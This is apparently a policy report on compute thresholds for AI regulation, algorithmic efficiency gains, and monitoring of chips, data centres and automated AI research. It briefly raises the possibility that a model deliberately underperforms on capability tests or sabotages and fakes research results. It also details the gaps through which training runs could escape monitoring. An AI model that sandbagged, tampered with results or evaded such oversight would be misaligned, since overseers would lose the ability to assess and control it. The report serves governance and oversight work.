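The Commission could allow for the delay by setting the new threshold below the level it needs today, but it would have to forecast efficiency gains. Barnett's range of 3× to 60× a year implies that the compute needed for a given capability would fall between 5-fold and 460-fold over 18 months. A threshold based on the low end would miss many capable models if progress were fast, and one based on the high end could cover hundreds of harmless models if progress were slow.

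The EU's current threshold of 10^25 operations already dates back to 2023, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. If efficiency improves 3× a year, 10^25 operations can now do what would have taken about 2.7 × 10^26 three years ago. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

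### More models above the line

The more visible complaint about the European threshold is that it covers too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Epoch AI's tracker showed more than 30 models above 10^25 operations on 8 May, compared with about 12 in late April. Training runs last for months, so the number is unlikely to have more than doubled in two weeks. The two figures were probably counted differently, for example with or without models whose compute is only estimated.

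A tracker's count of models also differs from the number the Commission oversees, since the Act applies only to models on the European market. The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the European 10^25, so it covers fewer models. California's revenue condition further reduces the number of companies with the full duties.

More models cross a fixed threshold because training compute keeps growing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, a developer whose largest run takes 2.5 × 10^24 operations reaches the European threshold a year later.

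Efficiency has the opposite effect. Suppose an ability takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train this year, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. Two developers each start by training with 5 × 10^24 operations. One quadruples its compute every year, while the other keeps it constant. After one year, the growing developer trains with 2 × 10^25 operations, has the ability and has to notify the Commission. After two years, the ability takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the other developer has it too, without using more compute or coming under the extra duties.

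The threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models but a shrinking share of the dangerous ones. A regulator who looks only at the number of models covered would raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable. With a threshold of 10^26, designation would probably be the only way to cover any of the four open-weight models compared earlier, including Kimi K3.

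## Thresholds that move, and triggers other than compute

A legislature could avoid slow revisions to the threshold by writing a formula into the law instead of a fixed number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act has no such formula.

### A threshold that falls with efficiency

The simplest formula divides the original threshold by the efficiency gained since:

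T(t) = T0 / A(t)

The threshold in year t is T(t) = T0/A(t), where T0 is the threshold in a base year and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency in year t relative to that year. A model trained with compute C has effective compute A(t) × C, so C exceeds T(t) exactly when effective compute exceeds T0. The formula therefore sets a fixed limit on effective compute, but developers only have to count operations.

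Suppose T0 is 10^25 operations, efficiency triples every year, and a worrying ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations in year 0. The last column of the table uses the price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $7 million for 10^25 operations.

| Year | Compute the ability takes | Adjusted threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | $7 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
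| 2 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $780,000 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $86,000 |

A fixed threshold of 10^25 would stop covering the ability after about a year and a half. The adjusted threshold stays at a fifth of the compute the ability takes, so it would always cover the ability.

But by year 4 many university groups could afford a run at the adjusted threshold, even without cheaper chips. The threshold would also be close to 10^23 FLOP, where the EU starts to treat models as general-purpose, so duties meant for the most advanced models would apply to nearly all general-purpose models. If efficiency grew ninefold a year, the threshold would fall that far in just over two years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, similarly forecast that a model as capable as those at its compute threshold, which cost more than $150 million at the time,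 would cost $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030.

The formula may also lower the threshold faster than safety requires. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If defenders learn to use AI better than attackers do, or society gets better at handling failures, a given AI ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly or rise.

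A single value of A won't fit every developer, either. Suppose that since the base year, efficiency has risen ninefold at a leading laboratory, fourfold at a follower and twofold at a university. A regulator who uses the middle figure to enforce a limit of 10^25 effective operations sets the threshold at 2.5 × 10^24. A run of 2.4 × 10^24 operations at the laboratory stays below the threshold, although its effective compute is 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the intended limit. A run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations at the university crosses the threshold, although its effective compute is only 5.2 × 10^24. Giving each developer its own A would solve this, but regulators would need to know how efficient each one's training methods are, which the leading companies keep secret. A single value also causes errors when methods save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones.

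Regulators also learn A late, because they have to measure it on finished models. With a six-month-old figure, the threshold is 1.7 times too high if efficiency triples every year, and three times too high if it grows ninefold a year. The error is therefore largest when AI is speeding up research, which is when an automatic formula would be most useful.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a simpler method, lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This requires only a test and a reliable compute figure for one model. But one unusual model could change the rule for everyone. If that model was trained on a stronger model's outputs, developers without access to such outputs would face a threshold based on a reduction in compute they can't achieve.

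### A threshold that rises with the largest run

Others want to raise the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

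The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. The moving threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. These figures are probably too low, because the underlying database lists only notable models.

Raising the threshold as the largest runs grow keeps regulators' workload steady and helps them concentrate on new dangers, but known dangers fall below the threshold sooner. Suppose an ability takes as much compute as today's largest run, and the threshold is a tenth of that. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed threshold covers the ability for 2.1 years. If the threshold also rises fourfold a year along with the largest run, it covers the ability for only 11 months.

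*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance instead of compute, covering general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, would probably qualify, but would probably fall below a compute threshold of 10^26. The number of models covered depends on the pace of progress, because fewer models can match last year's best when progress slows than when it speeds up. The definition can also miss a model with one dangerous skill and poor general scores.

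### Testing what a model can do

A test for a specific dangerous ability could find a model that has this ability but falls below a compute threshold, and it works equally well whether the developer saved compute through better methods, distillation or longer reasoning. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, as a systemic-risk model because of its advanced capabilities.

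A lower compute threshold for biology could also cover ESM3. The 2023 US executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure this made sense, because researchers knew little about how models' biological abilities grow with compute. Specialised biological tools also use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful could cover a great many developers.

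Developers can test a model's abilities during or after training, but forecasts of those abilities before training are unreliable. A rule based on tests therefore can't require a developer in advance to protect a training run against theft. Negative results are also weak evidence, since it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could deliberately make the model underperform, or the model could do so itself.

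The right level for a threshold is also unsettled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives common thresholds for misuse from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties, but lacks important estimates for biology. Its threshold for automated AI research is an increase in the rate of AI progress. A regulator could apply this to a laboratory with a long record of models, but could hardly apply it to a newcomer with only one model.

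*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. A law could require testing, but it would then need some other criterion to decide who has to test.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the developer's size as the trigger. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Bommasani and colleagues cite a similar rule in American banking law, under which banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

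A spending trigger works before training, because large companies plan their budgets. It also handles the case that most concerns regulators when AI does AI research, in which a company uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a better architecture, then trains a successor below the threshold. Under a compute rule, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor counts because a covered model helped to design it, how much human help changes the answer, and whether the successor's own successors count. A spending rule avoids these questions because it covers the company and all its models.

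*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier proposal by Ball, would cover a company's research practices and the models it uses only internally. The law could then also address the theft of training methods, which might let another developer train a dangerous model with little compute.

Spending is a better trigger than revenue for this purpose. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could spend $1 billion on research years before its annual revenue reached California's $500 million threshold. Research spending also includes the cost of experiments and AI labour, most of which a count of training compute leaves out. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

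The $1 billion limit can miss small developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs less than 1% of that amount, so a company can train a very capable model without coming near the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, but they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure if such models spread widely.

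### Users and combinations

The number of users helps to identify models whose failures would affect many people, even if training them took little compute. When the EU decides whether to designate a model, it presumes high market impact if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But regulators can't count users before release, and the count is little help in assessing a model that its developer keeps for internal research or that attackers run on their own chips.

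Combining triggers can fill some of these gaps if a model has to meet only one of them. California's vetoed SB 1047 required new models to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so it would have missed any that fell below either one. Requiring only one would have covered more models, both dangerous and harmless.

Using compute to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend, keeps testing affordable. But the tests can then only clear models above the compute threshold, and they miss any capable model below it.

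Another combination uses compute to identify companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law under which a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties for all its risky activities. This would cover the smaller successor in their example if the same company trained it.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them and adopted California's wording, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal AI centre to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

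### What critics and defenders disagree about

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the scientific case against compute thresholds, drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. It argues that capability depends on data, architecture and post-training as well as compute, and that risk depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. Its examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. That example compares size rather than training compute, and small models often train on more text. But the measured efficiency gains support the general claim that capability depends on more than compute.

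In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball objects to compute thresholds because of the incentives companies face. Banks generally want to grow, so they don't try to stay below a size threshold, but AI companies want to reduce compute even without regulation because it is a cost. Ball thinks raising the threshold would cover only large companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Keeping the threshold fixed would eventually bring much of the industry under supervision.

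*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, replies that regulators need some cheap way to choose which models to test, because testing every new model would waste thousands of evaluations and could ruin start-ups. Like Heim and Koessler, it agrees with the critics that compute is a crude measure of risk, so evidence that compute is crude doesn't settle the dispute.

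Transformer and Ball disagree about which danger a threshold should catch. Transformer focuses on detecting new dangerous abilities when they first appear, which it predicts will happen in the largest training runs. It deliberately leaves aside how to deal with the same abilities once smaller models have them, which is Ball's main concern. Efficiency growth strengthens Ball's argument because smaller models gain these abilities sooner. It matters less for detecting first appearances, as long as the leading companies keep using efficiency gains to build stronger models.

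Regulators may find it harder to tell which model will be a big step forward. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs while progress came from larger pre-training runs, but sees growing evidence that this period is ending. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, was better than many leading models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning and inference compute as well. But Ansari warns in *Beyond Training* that better methods also reduce the compute needed for capable inference, so this measure would become outdated too.

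The two sides also disagree about how quickly compute will become less useful as a filter. Heim and Koessler expected a gradual decline, which would leave time to revise the threshold, and they recommended checking it at least every couple of months. Recent efficiency growth is most directly relevant to their expectation that the decline would be gradual.

It also weakens the claim that compute thresholds spare small developers. The claim holds if the threshold rises, or if it stays fixed while training runs remain expensive. But the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same dangerous ability, and eventually it will cover small developers too.

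Efficiency data can't settle whether large companies would behave responsibly without supervision, or how much paperwork is worth accepting to find an additional dangerous model. Ball is more trusting of the companies than Heim and Koessler, who point out that governments may want to check what developers report about their own models.

### A small developer with a powerful AI researcher

Suppose that nine months ago, the model best at finding software flaws took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Published methods have since cut this to a third. A start-up with 15 employees now rents an AI system that can do research, whose experiments cut the requirement by another factor of ten. The start-up matches the older model with a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of its total research compute. The company spends $30 million a year and has no customers yet.

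The table assumes that the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations and that T0 was 10^25 nine months ago.

| Trigger | Does it cover the start-up's model? | When regulators could know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | No | Before training |
| T0 / A, using published methods (3.3 × 10^24) | No | Before training |
| T0 / A, using the start-up's own methods (3.3 × 10^23) | Yes | After training |
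| A tenth of the largest run (5 × 10^25) | No | Before training |
| Test for finding software flaws | Yes, if someone runs it | After training |
| Within a year of the best models | Only if it is good at other tasks too | After training |
| Research spending above $1 billion | No | Before training |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | After the financial year |
| 10,000 business users | Not at first | After release |
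| All research compute above 10^25 | Yes (2 × 10^25) | Before the final run |
| A covered model helped to design it | Yes, if the AI researcher is above the threshold | Before training |

Only the last two triggers cover the start-up before its final training run. A strict reading of the EU's guidelines might require counting all research compute when AI runs the experiments. That count would no longer cover the start-up if the AI researcher became better at choosing experiments. With a third as many experiments, the total would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

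A rule covering every model that a covered model helped to design would apply to the start-up however little compute it used. But it would also apply to every other company that used the same AI researcher, including those training harmless models.

Testing this model is the most accurate option, but nobody has a reason to do it before the model's release. The company that rents out the AI researcher may be the only outsider able to notice the work earlier, if it has to report how customers use its system for AI research. If the start-up had run an open-weight model on its own chips, there would be no such company.

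## Monitoring chips and data centres

A developer that doesn't declare a training run still has to buy or rent chips, put them in a building and supply them with power. Governments could follow these traces instead of relying on the developer's word, but so far they mostly haven't. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States under its 2023 order all depended on companies to report their own compute, and Ansari finds that none of them set up an independent technical check.

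*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides compute-based monitoring into three tasks. Inspectors have to follow new chips from the factory to a known data centre, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and check what the chips in known data centres are doing.

### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore record nearly every new AI chip before it is sold, but such a register is still a proposal.

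The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari notes that these controls include no way to verify where a chip goes after it is sold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

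The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, would close part of this gap. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for chips sold abroad. The options include on-site audits and signals from the chip itself. With signals, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server.

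The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them. This is only Foster's account, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States or require a record of what any chip computes.

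Reporting requirements for data centres have weakened. Until January 2025, the 2023 executive order required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at top speed. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of that size reaches the European threshold of 10^25 operations in under three days. The rule therefore didn't cover many smaller clusters that could reach the threshold within a few months.

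Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. H100s running at 40% of top speed take about 6.9 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a tenth, the provider would have to warn before 690,000 chip-hours, and more ordinary customers would trigger the warning. One provider's records also don't show what a customer rents elsewhere.

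### Telling training from other work

A customer who uses a million chip-hours may be training a model or running one for users. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measures such as power use and network traffic. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and researchers don't know how well the software works when an operator tries to hide training.

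An electricity meter outside the operator's control could provide some independent evidence of AI training. Training alternates between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results between chips, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, giving the power use a rhythm that is absent when a model answers users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar to detect this rhythm, because the method can follow the changes in frequency that occur as some chips slow down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of samples.

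A day has 288 five-minute samples, so a site that only serves users would set off about three false alarms a day. Judging a whole day's samples together can lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, but 10,000 sites would still produce ten false alarms a day. The power data were also simulated, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

Detecting training doesn't show how many operations a run uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of everything its chips do, and a verifier reruns some of the recorded jobs to check that the record is accurate. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

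Ruling out a secret training run gets harder as training becomes more efficient, because smaller runs start to matter. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, slightly more than a training run of 10^25 operations needs. To rule out a run of that size, the verifier has to account for only about 4% of those hours. The share rises to just over 90% for a run of 10^24 operations and 99% for 10^23. Spreading a run over a longer period makes it harder still to rule out, since 10^24 operations are less than 1% of what the site can do in a year.

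Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers users mostly sends and receives text. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an outside link that can carry little more than text. At 40% of top speed, 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10^25 operations but less than eight months to perform 10^24. The groups would therefore have to get smaller as training becomes more efficient and needs fewer operations.

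The most direct check would be a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 tiny security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. H100s already have counters for operations, but engineers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls at least 400-fold in that time. Adding a separate secure processor to existing chips could be faster, and Scher and Thiergart think companies could design and test one version in less than two years.

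| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced AI chips | In force in the United States |
| Cloud providers' usage records | Exist for billing |
| Federal reports on large American clusters | Ended in January 2025 |
| Location checks on exported chips | Bill in Congress |
| Register of all new AI chips | Proposal |
| Software that recognises training | Works with cooperative operators |
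| Power meters that recognise training | Tested on simulated data |
| Tamper-proof compute meters in chips | Early research |

### The smallest cluster that matters

Rearranging the earlier formula for the length of a training run gives the number of chips it needs:

n = C / (p × u × T)

The table's figures are based on an assumed top speed (p) of 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilisation (u) and 30-day months. The length of the run (T) is in seconds.

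| Length of run | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9,600 | 960 |
| 3 months | 3,200 | 320 |
| 6 months | 1,600 | 160 |
| 12 months | 800 | 80 |

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they process faster than longer ones, and run at half their top speed. Each H100 then does 2.5 times as many operations per second as in the table, so 1,000 chips complete 10^25 operations in about 117 days, and 100 chips complete 10^24 in the same time.

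Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Every cluster in the table is smaller than that. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a cluster of 320 doesn't need the large power lines that reveal a giant data centre. To find small clusters, governments would depend more on sales records, compulsory registration, inspections and whistleblowers.

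Smaller clusters can fit in more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners but located only 15% in specific data centres, though it searched only for large ones. Together, the 20.2 million chips could carry out about 6,300 three-month runs of 10^25 operations at once, or 63,000 of 10^24. Even if governments tracked 99% of the chips, the other 1% could carry out 63 of the larger runs or 630 of the smaller ones.

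Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres fails first as efficiency rises. They expect chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites to remain much more effective, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. This is convincing for chip tracking, but for known sites it depends on the method. Switching the chips off works at any threshold, while compute accounting needs increasingly complete records. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, but every year of untracked sales makes that search larger.

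### Training across several sites

Distributed training, in which chips in different places work on the same model, further reduces the size of the sites that monitors need to track. Companies have ordinary reasons to want it, such as the difficulty of getting enough power at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of the largest American utility as saying that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". A company could instead build several smaller data centres near existing power plants and use them as one.

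Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* distinguishes a company training across several large sites from a more radical version, in which thousands of small data centres or individuals pool their spare chips over the internet. The company is still easy to identify if regulators count all the chips in a run rather than assessing each building separately. With thousands of small participants, there may be no large site to find. Efficiency gains reduce the total number of chips a run needs, and distributed training splits that smaller total across sites, so the two effects multiply.

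Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to track chips rather than buildings. Barnett adds that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or allow fewer chips in them, though this would require more intrusive monitoring. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, asks whether decentralized training will end compute thresholds for good. Ball had already accepted the thresholds only as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government.

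### An agreement that also limits research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. No government has adopted the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

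| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the smallest of the open-weight models compared earlier, took about four times the maximum compute. In an emergency, the coalition's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the leading members would have to agree to keep the change. A European delegated act, by comparison, is estimated to take 9 to 18 months. Inspectors would also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which would give governments early evidence if the same compute was producing better models.

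Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

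The limit of 16 chips is based on how long a training run takes. Under the agreement's assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be matched with 10^22 in 4.2 years. Someone could then train the equivalent model in about a week on 16 unmonitored chips without asking for approval. If the compute needed fell ninefold a year, this would become possible in 2.1 years.

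The agreement therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover distributed training, better AI chips, and general training methods that greatly improve models or reduce the compute they need. The coalition would ban some of this work and supervise the rest, but research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

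### What governments can't take back

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a co-author of the agreement, lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is rated reversible, since a new government or a crisis could change the state's policy. Barnett rates the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "Almost Impossible".

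This rating makes sense because a government can confiscate chips but can't make people forget a training method. Research restrictions can slow future gains but don't reverse existing ones, so a given chip limit protects less the longer it is delayed. The draft agreement dates from November 2025. If efficiency has tripled since then, the limit would now have to be about five chips instead of 16 to give the same protection. If efficiency triples again over the next year, the limit would have to be below two.

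Automating AI research creates a further problem because the proposed checks on research depend on people doing it. Top researchers are few, so others may notice if several leave to join a secret project. Officials can interview them, and any of them might become a whistleblower. An AI system that does the same work has no career to track, and its owner can run more copies without hiring anyone. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems did the research.

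Governments would also have to monitor what trained models do, which is much harder. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open-weight models take up around 1,000 gigabytes, so an unmonitored cluster could run one of these models. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains.

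Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before AI could automate research. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up research much. That view is now doubtful, because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

Barnett's recommendations are more modest than the agreement. Barnett recommends that governments find out where existing chips are, require location checks in new ones and encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. Governments would also keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. These steps would not stop AI development, but they would preserve the option to stop it later. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so the case for acting early depends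 on how much governments are willing to give up to keep that option.

### Intrusion, rivals and lost research

Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that without an agreement, a handful of people in one company could control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also note that American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors. That precedent suits large data centres better than clusters of 17 chips. International inspectors monitor about 700 nuclear facilities, while there could be many thousands of relevant chip clusters. If efficiency kept rising, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong. They propose restricting research before that happens, which would protect homes by intruding more on laboratories.

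Rival states may also refuse to let each other's inspectors in, especially at military sites. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors on site can often make up for immature technology. But they say that rerunning another country's computing jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets, and they call this "a tall order".

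*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check declared work without processors that both sides trust. The verifier records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves the data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared jobs match those fingerprints. The method works only at sites the verifier knows about, and the proposal doesn't address which jobs an agreement should allow. The comparison with the START arms treaties is weaker for research than for chips, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count missiles or chips.

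Limiting research has the most obvious drawback, and Scher and colleagues agree that it is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary because progress could continue through better methods if only compute were limited. A sudden breakthrough could also leave governments no time to react. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Exemptions for specific uses would reduce the harm but would be hard to define, because an optimiser that reduces the compute needed to train a medical model may do the same for a general-purpose one.

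## Monitoring AI research itself

Inspectors can track AI research through the chips and money it uses, even though they can't count the ideas it produces. AI systems that do research run on chips, as do the experiments they start, and both add to a company's costs well before a better training method reaches a large training run. If the research goes well, the company's models also start to improve faster. A regulator who saw these changes could revise a compute threshold early, instead of learning about a method that needs less compute only after a company has used it to train a model below the threshold.

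Research by AI can also leave better records than research by people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents produce detailed logs, and that a company can watch them continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with human staff. This partly offsets Barnett's concern that AI systems doing research have no careers for officials to track. But the logs belong to the company, so outsiders see only what it chooses to show them or what the law requires it to disclose.

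### Fourteen measurements

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work. Some bear directly on efficiency gains, while others mainly help show whether a company's reported gains are real.

| Metric | What it would reveal about efficiency gains |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could find savings, before it has found any |
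| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything to the search |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage by AI | Whether the company would notice faked results |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating | How likely AI is to fake results |
| 5. Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | The gains themselves |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work |
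| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI helps choose the methods for large runs |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Whether they run experiments or check AI's work |
| 9. Defects in AI-written code and analyses | How many reported gains may be errors |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether AI has tampered with results |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | How much human labour the gains took |
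| 12. Division of compute between activities | How much compute goes to experiments and AI researchers |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to chips |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | Whether AI can start a large training run by itself |

Only the fifth metric directly measures the fall in compute requirements that makes thresholds outdated. Chan and colleagues define it as the percentage by which the compute needed for a given score falls each year. Percentages obscure differences between fast rates of progress. A threefold fall is a reduction of 67%, a ninefold fall 89% and a 60-fold fall 98%, so the difference between a threshold that lasts for years and one that lasts for months can look small. Reporting the fall as a multiple would avoid this. A yearly figure would also come too late to distinguish an accelerating process from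 a slowing one.

Companies could calculate a rough figure from models and tests they already have. They might have to train extra models that they would never use in a product to get an accurate one. The figure also doesn't show what caused the measured gain, since better methods, better data and larger training runs can all contribute.

How a company divides its compute among uses and compute's share of its research spending are easier to collect, because companies already track both for their budgets. If a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on staff and other research costs, compute's share is 60%. If it spends $2.4 billion and $600 million a year later, the share rises to 80%. AI may have taken over more of the research, or the company may just have paid for a larger training run. The division of compute helps distinguish these explanations. If running models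 for the company's own staff has grown from 5% to 20% of all compute while the share for customers has stayed the same, AI is probably doing much more of the research.

Even this can mislead, because efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. A company could double its AI labour without using more chips for it.

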